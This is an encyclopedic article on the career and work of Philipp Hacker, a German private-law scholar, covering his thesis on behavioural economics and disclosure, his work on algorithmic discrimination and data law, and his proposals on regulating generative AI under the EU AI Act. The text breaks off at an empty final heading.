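# Philipp Hacker: career and work of a legal scholar of AI regulation

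## Legal training and the doctorate on behavioural economics, 2004 to 2016

Philipp Hacker (born 1985) is a German scholar of private law. He is a professor at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), where his chair covers the law and ethics of the digital society. Public bodies and journalists consult him because he works on practical questions that artificial intelligence raises for European law, such as who pays when a system causes harm. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists advice to UN, German and EU institutions on AI regulation and more than 200 media citations and interviews.

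### The German route to a law chair

German lawyers take two state examinations. Students sit the first after roughly four to five years of university study. They then complete a practical clerkship of about two years, rotating through courts, a prosecutor's office, public administration and law firms. The second examination comes at the end of the clerkship, and those who pass it are qualified to become judges or practise as lawyers. The federal states run both examinations, so candidates compare their results across a state rather than within one university.

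Those who want an academic career then write a book-length thesis for the Dr. iur., the German doctorate in law. Two professors usually examine it, and *summa cum laude* is the highest grade. Candidates must also publish the thesis, which often happens the year after the doctorate. The next step is the habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification that usually rests on a second major book and traditionally qualifies the holder for a chair. Hacker passed his first state examination in 2009, completed his habilitation in June 2020 and took up his chair that September.

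### Munich, Berlin and Yale

Hacker enrolled in law at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich in October 2004. From 2003 to 2005 he also took university-level mathematics classes, including topology and fractal geometry. By his account, he finished the first state examination in July 2009 in the top 0.5 percent of his class in Bavaria, and the second in May 2012 in the top 1 percent in Berlin and Brandenburg. He went to Berlin for the clerkship between the two examinations, according to European University Viadrina's *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hacker appointed first professor of the European New School* (2020).

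Sources differ slightly on what he studied. His 2026 CV lists only law at Munich. A profile by the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, where he later held a fellowship, lists law, philosophy and German literature at Munich, Salamanca and Yale. The KrimDok library record *Hacker, Philipp 1985-* lists the same three subjects, but only at Munich and Salamanca. Neither the profile nor the library record mentions a degree in philosophy or literature, so he probably took these subjects alongside law. His study of philosophy shows in his doctoral thesis, which has sections on Kant, John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas.

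He became a doctoral candidate at Humboldt University of Berlin in July 2012. From October 2013 to May 2014 he studied for an LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, at Yale Law School. According to his CV, he received "Honors", the top grade, in all his graded classes. He also published his first book in 2013, *FairEconomy*, on the global economic order after the financial crisis, with Wolfgang Fikentscher and Rupprecht Podszun. In October 2014 he joined the chair of the private law scholar Stefan Grundmann at Humboldt as a research assistant.

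Grundmann and Gerhard Wagner examined the thesis, and Hacker reports that both graded it *summa cum laude*. His CV ends his doctoral candidacy in February 2016, the month in which the EUI says he completed the doctorate, and dates the award to March. The thesis won the Humboldt Law Faculty Dissertation Award.

### What is wrong with disclosure

Hacker published his thesis as a 1,062-page book, *Verhaltensökonomik und Normativität* ("Behavioural Economics and Normativity", 2017). It challenges what he calls the disclosure paradigm, the approach in private law that protects people mainly by giving them information before they decide. A bank explains the risks of a fund, or an online shop sets out its terms, and the customer is then free to choose. The economic argument for this approach is respectable. Sellers know more than buyers, and buyers who cannot tell good offers from bad ones overpay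 or stay away. If the law makes sellers reveal what they know, buyers can compare offers, and competition can improve them without the state dictating the content of contracts.

All of this depends on what the customer does with the information. Behavioural economics, which studies how people actually decide, gives reasons for doubt.

People have limited attention. They can compare only a few items at a time, and each additional item makes them less likely to notice the one that matters. In *Learning and the Law*, Dimitropoulos and Hacker (2017) cite a study of American mortgages in which the vast majority of borrowers in 2009 spent less than a minute on the complex disclosures. People who do read disclosures may still judge badly. For example, an investor with an optimism bias can understand a warning about losses but assume that it applies to other people.

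People with sound attention and judgement can still make mistakes through lack of willpower. The thesis covers the standard model of these mistakes, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a person counts everything in the future at only a fraction β of its value, on top of ordinary discounting. For example, if β is 0.5 and we ignore ordinary discounting, consider a subscription that takes 10 units of effort to cancel, with a saving worth 15 units one month later. A subscriber who plans today to cancel next week halves both figures and expects a gain of 2.5. When next week comes, she counts the effort in full but still halves the saving, so she expects a loss of 2.5 and puts it off again. Better disclosure would not help her, because she already knew the effort and the saving involved.

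Some evidence supports disclosure. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned the mortgage forms, testing a hundred formats over a year and a half. It settled on a layered form built around a standardised table, and consumers given the right form made intricate trade-offs between loans. Dimitropoulos and Hacker present this as a model. A fair conclusion is that untested disclosures often fail and that careful design can fix much of the attention problem, though problems of will remain.

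In *The Behavioral Divide*, Hacker compared rulings by American and EU courts and agencies. He found that the American institutions increasingly took behavioural findings into account, while those in the EU still relied on the model of the rational actor. In *More Behavioral vs. More Economic Approach* (2016), he traced the difference to social norms and expectations.

### Why the findings do not write the law

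Hacker spends several hundred pages of the thesis on the obstacles before he turns from biases to remedies, and this is the more original part of the project. He sees uncertainty on two levels: nobody knows exactly how rational the people in a given market are, and it is unclear which policy aims the new techniques should serve.

The factual problem is difficult because biases can work in opposite directions. A shopper may buy an overpriced warranty because they overestimate the chance that a machine will break down, yet underestimate what the instalment plan will cost. Laboratory results may also not hold in real markets. A legislator therefore often cannot tell whether the people concerned have a bias, which way it runs or how strong it is.

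Hacker's answer comes from decision theory. Where no reliable probabilities are available, one can still compare rules by their worst outcomes and pick the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. This is the maximin rule, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in his theory of justice. Invented numbers show how it works:

| Rule | Benefit if buyers are rational | Benefit if buyers are biased |
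|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | 10 | 2 |
| Disclosure plus a reminder | 9 | 7 |
| Ban on the product | 3 | 5 |

Maximin selects the reminder, whose worst result is 7. The legislator can make this choice without knowing how many buyers are biased, as long as it knows that a reminder burdens rational buyers little and helps biased buyers a good deal. The table also shows why the rule is contentious. Without the reminder, maximin would prefer the ban to plain disclosure because the ban's worst result is 3 and disclosure's is 2, although rational buyers would lose 7 units under the ban and biased buyers would gain 3. Hacker discusses such criticism at length. His resulting principle is that the law should allow for limited rationality when in doubt, and he combines it with guidelines for weighing the interests on each side.

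The problem of aims would remain even if psychologists settled every factual question. Hacker denies that "debiasing", the correction of mistaken beliefs, is neutral, because choosing which errors to correct means choosing which goals count. Buyers may care about the price, the quality and the conditions under which a product was made, and a rule that corrects only their mistakes about price draws attention to price and away from the rest.

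Legislators need a normative standard, which behavioural economics cannot supply. Law and economics usually relies on efficiency, which Hacker criticises for ignoring distribution. He adds that people tend to value a thing more once they own it, so a calculation of total benefit can depend on who owned it at the start. Drawing on Rawls and Habermas, he turns to fair procedures for settling aims, and he proposes fairness and the common good as his own contributions to that debate. He argues that behavioural tools should go well beyond helping people avoid their own mistakes and be used to make markets fairer, above all in consumer and capital markets law.

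### The alternatives, and an online purchase

In his thesis, Hacker sets out four kinds of response. The mildest is information designed for real readers, with short first layers and standard tables. The second is devices that make a decision more deliberate, such as a duty to choose actively or a cooling-off period. The third is specifically behavioural tools: default rules, debiasing, and "fairness nudges" that steer people towards fair conduct. The fourth and most intrusive is substantive standards, which include liability for exploiting biases, price caps and bans. He tests each kind against the same goals, including real freedom of contract and the prevention of market failure.

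Article 6 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive requires an online shop selling a tumble dryer, for example, to disclose more than twenty items, many with sub-items. The buyer most likely scrolls past them and places the order. Dimitropoulos and Hacker call the directive "a prime example of information overload" and criticise the European Commission for testing neither the effect of these lists on consumers nor any other format.

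Under Hacker's approach, the shop would first show the buyer a short notice with key facts, such as the full price and her right to return the dryer, and leave the rest for those who want it. EU law already gives her fourteen days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. This helps if she ordered hastily, but once the dryer is in her home she may value it more than she did when ordering, and let the deadline pass. Hacker therefore discusses a second notice to remind her of the right, and he drafts his own wording for the instructions.

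He also questions whether the right should be mandatory, since all buyers pay for returns through higher prices, even those who never send anything back. One option he examines would let the parties agree to drop the right but forbid the seller to remove it through standard terms, which hardly anyone reads. Where a seller systematically exploits its customers' biases, Hacker looks to damages rather than better notices.

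### Paternalism and the question of who is biased

Critics of behavioural regulation object that the state should not steer adults and lacks the knowledge to do so well. Hacker answers the charge of paternalism by starting from private autonomy, the freedom to arrange one's own legal affairs. He interprets this freedom substantively, as requiring a real chance to decide as well as a signature. A rule that improves the decision can then serve autonomy, provided the steering is open or people accept it voluntarily.

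This works well for a clearer form or a reminder, but less well for fairness nudges, which push people towards ends they may not share. The case for those nudges rests mainly on Hacker's argument about legitimate aims. He is also wary of steering that people do not notice. When Rutgers University made double-sided printing the default, paper use fell by 44 percent, yet Dimitropoulos and Hacker find such results unsatisfactory, because people "choose" the default mostly out of inertia and learn nothing from it.

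The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, direct it at the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, but it applies to Hacker as well. They argue that regulators can at best learn about particular types of people in particular circumstances, and that this knowledge does not generalise to a varied population. The maximin argument lets a legislator act without knowing how common a bias is, but the legislator must still judge how much a rule would help biased people and burden everyone else, which is among the things Rizzo and Whitman doubt the state can know.

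Hacker's boldest reply is to tailor legal rules to individuals. *Personalizing EU private law* (Hacker, 2017) observes that consumers differ enormously in rationality, vulnerability and wealth, although the law puts them in one category. Companies already use data analysis to distinguish between their customers, and Hacker proposes that lawmakers do the same. The complexity of a disclosure could vary with the reader. Bank customers who repeatedly overdraw their accounts could have a lower default cap on overdraft charges than other customers. Even usury law, which restricts grossly unfair bargains, could take individual differences into account.

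Hacker argues that tailoring legal rules to individuals serves equality before the law, though it may seem to breach it. In his view, a uniform rule affects unlike people unequally, and personal rules would make those differences legally relevant. Busch's *Implementing Personalized Law* likewise proposed consumer and privacy disclosures that fit an individual's preferences and need for information. Hacker extends the principle to nudges and binding rules, where a mistake about the person does more harm.

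Personalisation addresses the objection that populations vary, but it requires someone to hold a behavioural profile of each citizen. Hacker relies on pseudonyms and a "legal blockchain", a shared record of the relevant parameters, to keep this compatible with privacy. The data also do not establish what a person really wants. Repeated overdrafts may reflect weak self-control, or they may reflect a low income and sensible use of the only credit available, and customers in these two situations need different rules.

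## Fellowships, algorithmic fairness and the habilitation, 2016 to 2020

Legal rules that fit the individual require data about the individual, and after his doctorate Hacker made such data his main subject. He spent just over four years as a postdoc, working towards his habilitation. Hacker's 2026 CV gives the dates of his posts, several of which overlapped:

| Dates | Post | Main work |
|---|---|---|
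| March 2016 to June 2020 | Postdoc at Stefan Grundmann's chair, Humboldt University of Berlin | Habilitation |
| March 2016 to June 2020 | Associate member, Centre for Law, Economics and Society, University College London (UCL) | Leading the project "Digital Finance" |
| September 2016 to September 2017 | Max Weber Fellow, European University Institute, Florence | Law and algorithms |
| April 2017 to September 2020 | Research fellow, Centre for Blockchain Technologies, UCL | Blockchain |
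| November 2017 to December 2018 | A.SK Fellow, WZB Berlin Social Science Center | Article on algorithmic discrimination |
| January 2019 to August 2020 | AXA Postdoctoral Fellow, Humboldt | Fairness project and writing the habilitation |

Hacker was also a research assistant at Grundmann's chair until August 2016, and again for about two months between his time in Florence and at the WZB. His 2022 CV still lists the blockchain fellowship as current, while his 2026 CV lists it as ending in September 2020.

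### From consumers to algorithms

Hacker changed subject as he was finishing his doctorate. According to the EUI, he started a large project on economic regulation for the digital economy at the beginning of 2016. In Florence he planned to study "regulation of and with algorithms", meaning rules for algorithms and the use of algorithms to apply rules. He took an introductory course in Python programming there in 2017.

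His publications shifted in the same direction. In 2016 he was still comparing behavioural and economic approaches to law, and his 2017 article on personalised law combined consumer psychology with data analysis. His article on algorithmic discrimination followed in 2018. In 2019 he co-edited *Regulating Blockchain* with Ioannis Lianos, Georgios Dimitropoulos and Stefan Eich. In 2020 he published in a computer science journal, *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, with the computer scientist Meike Zehlike and the mathematician Emil Wiedemann.

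Hacker's earlier interest in the exploitation of consumers continued in his project on fairness in machine learning under EU law. The AXA Research Fund, which funded the project, singled out his plan to study discrimination and exploitation together and to treat machine learning as both a tool and an object of regulation. Hacker won the grant in 2017 but did not take up the fellowship until January 2019, after his best-known article on the project's theme had come out.

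### How a model discriminates

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. An employer who refuses to hire women discriminates directly, and the law allows only narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer has a broader defence in this case, because the criterion is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

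Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that these categories do not fit machine learning easily. A machine-learning model scores new cases using patterns it finds in past ones, so its scores will reflect any prejudice in those past cases. In his summary of the article, Hacker gives the example of a British medical school whose selection program drew on data about previously successful candidates, most of them white men, and continued to favour white men.

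Accurate data can also produce discrimination. For instance, the distance between an applicant's home and the workplace may predict performance, but if most applicants from the distant suburbs belong to an ethnic minority, distance acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Hacker classes both proxy discrimination and bias from training data as indirect discrimination in most cases, so the employer can invoke the broader defence.

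The following numbers illustrate the problem. An employer has 200 applicants and 120 interview places, and its model selects everyone who lives nearby.

| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby, invited | 80 | 40 |
| Far away, rejected | 20 | 60 |
| Invitation rate | 80% | 40% |

Suppose that 60 percent of nearby applicants would do the job well, against 40 percent of distant ones, whatever their ethnicity. If the employer invites 120 nearby applicants, it can expect 72 good candidates. If it instead invited 60 people from each ethnic group, choosing nearby applicants first, it would interview 100 nearby and 20 distant applicants and could expect 68 good candidates. Equal invitation rates would leave it with four fewer good candidates, and it would cite that loss in its defence.

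Now suppose that the 40 percent figure is wrong because supervisors used to underrate staff from the distant suburbs, and that the true figure is also 60 percent. Equal invitation rates would still yield 72 good candidates. The employer would lose nothing from equal rates, so its statistical defence would fail.

A rejected applicant gets the same letter in either case and does not know the invitation rates, let alone how supervisors rated earlier staff. EU law requires the employer to show that there was no discrimination, but only after she has found and established facts that suggest it. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer. Hacker adds that even a claimant who gets past this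 stage may have to "prove the model wrong", which she can hardly do without the data and the model.

### Borrowing the tools of data protection

Hacker proposes keeping the concepts of discrimination law but enforcing them through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR requires fair processing of personal data, and on his interpretation a discriminatory model breaches that duty. A company could then be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

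The investigative powers help more with the applicant's problem of proof. Data protection authorities can audit a company's processing, so in the hiring example they could obtain the selection figures and check the 40 percent estimate. Companies must also carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Hacker wants them to look for bias at that stage, before anyone is rejected. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he suggested that data protection law might also give victims rights of access to the data and models.

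The audit is the stronger of these tools. An applicant's right of access under the GDPR mainly covers her own data, but proving indirect discrimination requires comparing her with other applicants. But an auditor needs to know which applicants belong to the minority, and the GDPR restricts processing data on ethnic origin. An authority must also have the staff and the will to investigate, and any fine goes to the state rather than to the applicant.

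That December, specialists discussed some of these gaps with Hacker at a debate on the article held by the Brussels Privacy Hub (2018), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Participants suggested closer cooperation between data protection and equality regulators, or a specialised body with experts from both fields. According to the hub's report, they also discussed civil liability, and one participant proposed a model close to product liability because so many parties take part in building and using a system.

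Hacker also wants developers to build equal treatment into the software, which he calls "equality by design". His article with Zehlike and Wiedemann offers a way to do this by shifting the scores of different groups towards a common distribution, and the user decides how far to shift them. In the hiring example, 80 majority and 40 minority applicants get an interview without correction, and 60 from each group do with full correction. A setting in between might give 70 and 50 but lose two good candidates.

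Someone still has to choose the setting, and Hacker accepts that technology cannot make the law's choice between formal equality, which treats equal scores equally, and substantive equality, which looks at how groups fare. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell go further in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, arguing that European courts decide case by case whom to compare and how large a gap is too large, so no fixed formula can settle legality in advance. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) likewise find that the overlap between technical measures of fairness and legal discrimination is often unclear. Hacker's method can show a court the trade-offs of each choice, but it does not guarantee that an employer who uses it will win in court.

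### The habilitation: paying with data

Hacker wrote most of his habilitation thesis in 2019, while on the AXA fellowship. Grundmann and Axel Metzger assessed it, and Humboldt awarded the habilitation in June 2020. It came with a licence to teach six subjects, including civil and commercial law, copyright, IT law and legal theory.

Hacker (2020) published the thesis that year as a 775-page book, *Datenprivatrecht* ("Private Data Law"). It examines where the GDPR meets the German Civil Code (BGB). Contract law holds people to their promises, while the GDPR protects a fundamental right and lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time. The two conflict in practice when someone uses data in place of money.

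A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services applies consumer contract law to deals in which, for example, a free navigation app passes its users' movements to advertisers. The text, quoted by Wendehorst (2022) in *Zahlen mit Daten*, exempts traders who process the data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. An app that uses location data solely to calculate routes would be exempt on this basis.

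Under the GDPR, a user's consent must be voluntary, which is doubtful when a company demands it as a condition of a service. In Hacker's view, such consent is presumed involuntary, but the company can rebut the presumption, for example by pointing to an equivalent service elsewhere on the market. He does not regard a later withdrawal of consent as a breach of contract. However, the company need not keep serving the user for nothing, and he examines its rights to withhold the service or end the contract.

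The problem is harder if the app never had valid consent. Under section 134 of the BGB, a contract that violates a statutory prohibition is generally void. Applying this rule would deprive the user of her claim to the service, so a law meant to protect her would leave her worse off. Hacker therefore argues that unlawful data processing need not void the contract with the user, but he treats contracts between companies that trade unlawfully in other people's data as void.

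Hacker also argues that courts should be able to review the "data price", meaning whether users hand over too much data in exchange. Judges can strike out unfair standard terms, but they normally don't review the price, because customers notice prices and competition limits them. Few users, however, can tell how much data they are handing over or what it is worth. In extreme cases, he would apply the BGB's ban on immoral transactions, which German courts use against extortionate loans.

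If the app leaks the user's movements, she can claim damages under the GDPR, and Hacker asks whether German law gives her a further claim. EU law takes precedence over national law, so he considers whether the GDPR has dealt conclusively with the particular risk. If it has not, German law can supplement it as long as their aims are compatible. In contract law, he argues by analogy with investment advice that the provider also owes its customer the essential duties under the GDPR. He finds less room for further claims in tort law, because the GDPR's own damages rule generally takes priority for breaches of the German right to control information about oneself, except where the regulation leaves matters to the member states.

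### Consent by machine

All of this still relies heavily on consent, which has the weaknesses Hacker had found in disclosure generally. It can also be rational not to read a privacy notice. He nevertheless rejects the many claims that consent is obsolete. He proposes replacing informed consent with "technological" consent, in which software makes the decisions that people have no time to make.

A user would record her privacy preferences once in a digital assistant, which would then accept or refuse requests on her behalf. Hacker also considers assistants that decide with some independence. To attribute their decisions to the user, he borrows from the BGB's rules on agents, under which one person can make binding declarations for another.

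An assistant is of little use if every provider offers the same terms, so Hacker proposes a right to a "data-sparing option". Certain providers, such as social networks and search engines, would have to offer a version that collects less data, and a privacy score would show users how the versions differ. The navigation app, for example, might be free with tracking and cost a hypothetical three euros a month without it.

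The obvious objection is that privacy would become a luxury. This objection is particularly strong because Hacker himself sees something egalitarian in payment by data, which everyone can offer to a similar extent whatever their income. He replies that people who cannot afford the paid version would be no worse off than before, while others would gain a choice. He also proposes a form of price control to stop providers from setting prohibitive fees. His argument does not require most people to pay, since he defends the option partly as protection for a minority with strong preferences.

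That reply assumes that one person's choice doesn't affect others, but Hacker's own account of market failure gives reason to doubt this. Companies can draw conclusions about people who withhold their data from the data of similar people who share theirs. They can also treat refusal as a bad sign. A driver who pays for privacy may therefore get less of it than she paid for, especially if her neighbours disclose a lot. Because other people's choices contribute to the problem, individual choice cannot fully solve it, even with a good assistant.

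Grünberger (2021) published a ten-page review of the book in *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, a German private law journal. The book also won the 2020 science award of the German Foundation for Law and Computer Science. Hacker's CVs list the prize without naming the work, but he thanks the foundation in his foreword for honouring this book, and KrimDok records the award as one for the habilitation.

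## The Viadrina chair and the work on generative AI, since 2020

Hacker moved from Humboldt to European University Viadrina on 1 September 2020. He became the first professor of the European New School of Digital Studies (ENS), a joint venture of Viadrina and Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. The school is in Słubice, the Polish town across the river from Frankfurt (Oder). Viadrina planned four professorships there, with Hacker's covering law and ethics and the others covering information management, the sociology of technology, and political theory. The university in Poznań agreed to contribute computer science courses. The first degree programme, a master's in digital entrepreneurship, started that winter.

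Hacker holds a professorship at W3, the highest salary grade for professors at German universities, and sits on the school's board of directors. He also serves in Viadrina's law faculty, according to his profile on the website of re:publica, the Berlin digital conference.

Hacker's 2023 CV lists a research professorship from July 2023, but his 2026 CV lists only the chair he has held since September 2020. The European New School of Digital Studies profile *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hacker, LL.M. (Yale)* calls the post a "Research Chair". Most likely he kept the same chair and its terms changed in 2023.

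### Training data, RECSAI and the Oxford series

When he arrived, Hacker wanted to develop a legal framework for the data that companies use to train AI. The Fritz Thyssen Foundation had awarded him a grant for this in 2020, but he gave it up because, by his account, it was incompatible with the professorship. He still published *A Legal Framework for AI Training Data* (2021), in which he argued that EU law dealt with only some of the risks, which include poor-quality data, discrimination, and unclear rules on data use that can hold back innovation. The GDPR covers only personal data, and lawyers disagree about how much training data that includes, so he proposed quality rules that would apply to both personal and non-personal data.

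He spent September and October 2021 as a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies the networked society. In 2023 the Dieter Schwarz Foundation gave a grant to set up the International Expert Consortium on the Regulation, Economics and Computer Science of AI (RECSAI) and hold seven conferences. Hacker co-founded the group and leads it with Sarah Hammer of the Wharton School, according to a profile of him by the software company Taktile. He is also general editor of *Oxford Intersections on AI in Society*, an 11-volume series that Oxford University Press is publishing from 2025 to 2027.

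### Who is responsible for a chatbot

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, EU legislators had been negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, for more than a year. The European Commission had written its proposal mainly for single-purpose systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, whereas the same chatbot can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job candidates.

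Hacker took up the regulation of large generative AI models in January 2023 in a Verfassungsblog post, *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), whose technical section includes passages by ChatGPT, set in italics. Within weeks he followed it with a longer paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), written with Andreas Engel of Heidelberg University and Marco Mauer, a student assistant at the ENS. The final version appeared that June in the proceedings of a leading conference on algorithmic fairness.

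They begin by distinguishing the roles of the people and companies involved. The developer trains the model, and the deployer adapts it for a particular purpose. The user writes the prompts and uses the output, professionally or privately. The recipient reads or buys the result. One company can have several of these roles. The AI Act as adopted instead uses "deployer" for anyone who uses an AI system professionally.

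Suppose a company trains a language model and offers it as a chatbot. A parent uses the chatbot to write invitations to a child's birthday party. A software firm adapts the same model to score résumés, and an employer uses the firm's tool to decide whom to interview.

Hacker and colleagues would apply only minimum standards to the party invitation, the same ones that bind every developer of a large generative model. The parent would not have to tell the guests that a machine wrote it. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the software firm would have to meet the full high-risk rules for its résumé tool, including formal risk management. For example, it would have to consider whether the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, and correct any such problem before selling the tool.

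The firm cannot do this alone, since it did not train the model. It may need to know what the training data contained, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. The authors therefore want the law to make companies along the chain cooperate. They borrow from pre-trial discovery, in which a court can order a party to hand over documents under conditions that protect business secrets. They also borrow from the GDPR, which requires companies that jointly control data to agree on who does what.

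### Duties that apply to every model

The minimum standards would require developers and deployers to report where the training data came from, how they selected it, how well the model performs, and what they have done about incidents with harmful content. The standards would also require them to disclose greenhouse gas emissions where technically feasible.

Professional users would have to disclose which parts of their public content came from a model. The authors consider this crucial in journalism, research and education, where readers may want to check the facts more carefully. They admit that disclosure may add little when, for example, a sportswear company sells a shirt with an AI-generated design. They would still start with a general duty for professionals, to learn how people react to such labels.

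They focus on how models are used, but make an explicit exception for discrimination. Developers would have to audit their training data for misrepresentation of protected groups, with an effort proportionate to their size and the type of data. The paper suggests copying texts about nurses and doctors and swapping the male and female names in the copies, so that the training data includes both sexes in both professions. In the chatbot example, the developer would do this before the software firm received the model. This could reduce the bias in the résumé tool, though the firm would still have to test for what remained.

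The proposals on harmful content address a gap in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA covers services that host other people's content, but a chatbot produces its own. Hacker and colleagues would extend the DSA's system of notices to generative models. If someone found a prompt that made the chatbot write a hate campaign, they could send the prompt and the output to the developer, whose engineers would have to change the system or block the output. Notices from "trusted flaggers", such as registered volunteers and technically skilled campaign groups, would take priority.

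### Why most duties would follow the use

In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a draft that extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. A developer would have had to identify the foreseeable risks of every high-risk use its model might serve. If a model had 50 such uses with ten risks each, the developer would have to identify 500 risks, many of them in products that nobody would build. It would also have to plan countermeasures without knowing how a customer would set up the product.

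In May 2023, Hacker put the objection to the German parliament's digital committee in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*. He compared models to screws, which must meet aerospace standards if they go into a spaceship but not if a hardware shop sells them for use at home.

He also worried that rules meant to control powerful companies could leave them with fewer rivals. Google, Meta and Microsoft with OpenAI could pay for such an analysis, but most small companies and open-source developers could not. One of his examples was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which came out of a research project at the University of Munich.

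The European Parliament's draft of May 2023 used the term "foundation model", which Hacker preferred to the vaguer "general-purpose AI system". He also welcomed its rules on data and on cooperation between companies. But the draft required all developers of foundation models to assess and reduce a wide range of foreseeable risks, including those to health, basic rights, the environment and democratic institutions. In his view, this amounted to treating every such model as high-risk. He had already told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that he saw a "race to regulate something that the legislators weren't really ready for".

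The committee also asked him about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hacker replied that a pause could be a good idea if all relevant players took part and it lasted long enough to produce meaningful rules, but he considered neither condition realistic. He wanted regulation to focus on immediate problems such as data protection, discrimination and liability, without ignoring long-term risks.

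### The case for regulating the model

The screw comparison is helpful, but a faulty screw usually damages one object, whereas a flaw in a popular model recurs in every product built on it. If a thousand firms adapt the same model, it is cheaper for the developer to fix the flaw once than for each firm to find it and work around it. The comparison also leaves out that the developer may be the only one able to fix the flaw. Hacker accepts this reasoning for biased data and cybersecurity, so he puts both among the minimum standards.

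The other difficulty is that some dangers arise outside high-risk uses. The AI Act's list of those uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, but not asking a chatbot for help with malware or a disinformation campaign. Hacker told the committee that malicious use of models was arguably the greatest danger. His main remedy, the system of notices, mostly works after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. It works poorly for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot correct copies already downloaded.

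Developers can catch some of these problems by testing before release, without listing every conceivable product. For example, they can check whether a model will write working malware without knowing whether a bank or a school will buy it. Hacker and colleagues support releasing powerful models in stages, first to researchers and selected outsiders, which is already a form of risk control at the level of the model. Hacker's objection is convincing against a duty to study all possible uses, but much weaker against tests for a few severe dangers.

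### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The final AI Act (2024) combines both approaches, with strict rules for high-risk AI systems and separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives GPT-4 as an example of such a model and ChatGPT as an application built on it.

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must test the models, including by simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks,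 report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

| Subject | Hacker and colleagues, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All developers report sources and check for bias | Model providers publish a summary; bias checks apply to high-risk systems |
| Risk management | Full duties for high-risk uses only | High-risk systems and models with systemic risk |
| Cybersecurity | All large generative models | High-risk systems and models with systemic risk |
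| Harmful output | Notices, with priority for trusted flaggers | No such notice system for models |
| Climate | Disclosure of emissions where feasible | Documentation of energy use for the authorities |

Compared with the 2023 proposal, the Act is stricter on the risks of the largest models and more lenient on bias, since it does not require every model provider to check its training data for balance. In the example, the developer would document the model, pass information to the software firm and publish its summary. It would have to manage systemic risks only if the model was powerful enough. The firm would bear the high-risk duties for its résumé tool, much as Hacker and colleagues had proposed.

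The division is less clear when the firm changes the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data such as thousands of assessed résumés. Hacker and Matthias Holweg addressed such cases in a June 2025 paper, *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning*, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites on the boundary between models and systems. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the firm generally counts as a new model provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 90 units, the firm could generally use up to 30 without taking on a provider's duties.

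Few firms will come near that threshold, so it protects small companies from duties they could hardly meet. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The subtitle, *Federated Compliance for Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, fits the idea of shared duties that Hacker proposed in 2023.

### From critic to qualified supporter

By January 2024 the near-final text of the Act had leaked. Hacker discussed it with Björn Ommer, the Munich computer scientist behind Stable Diffusion, at Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024) ("Final Sprint for the AI Act"). Hacker said the Act was far from perfect but better than no regulation. He put its chance of passing at 85 percent and welcomed the likely failure of late opposition from Germany, France and Italy.

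He now called the rules for foundation models narrowly tailored and relatively proportionate. This was milder than his 2023 judgement, but the text had also changed. The heavy duties no longer covered every foundation model, which met much of his concern about small developers. The largest developers still had to assess risks without reference to a specific use, so he had accepted more regulation of models than he first proposed.

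He largely got what he wanted on copyright. In his testimony he had warned against making developers settle the copyright status of 20 million images individually. The final text required only a summary of the datasets, with some explanation, which he praised as a considerable simplification. But he called the loss of nearly all the sustainability rules a missed opportunity. He had wanted developers to compare the climate footprint of different types of model and choose the more sustainable one when performance was similar.

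His main complaint was that the AI Act overlaps with existing law. A medical device that uses AI must comply with both the Act and the medical device rules, and he thought legislators had coordinated the two badly. He argued that the extra bureaucracy would harm innovation, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small and medium-sized companies in the high-risk category, which includes parts of medicine and education where Europe badly needs AI. Ommer shared this concern and feared that small companies would need more lawyers than developers.

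Hacker wanted stricter rules on police use of facial recognition. The Act leaves enforcement largely to national authorities, so a Hungarian authority might have to stop the Hungarian police from identifying opposition demonstrators. He called for stronger European powers to intervene in such cases. He also considered the limits on identifying people from recorded footage far too weak, because the police could wait a few days to avoid the stricter rules on live surveillance.

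### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

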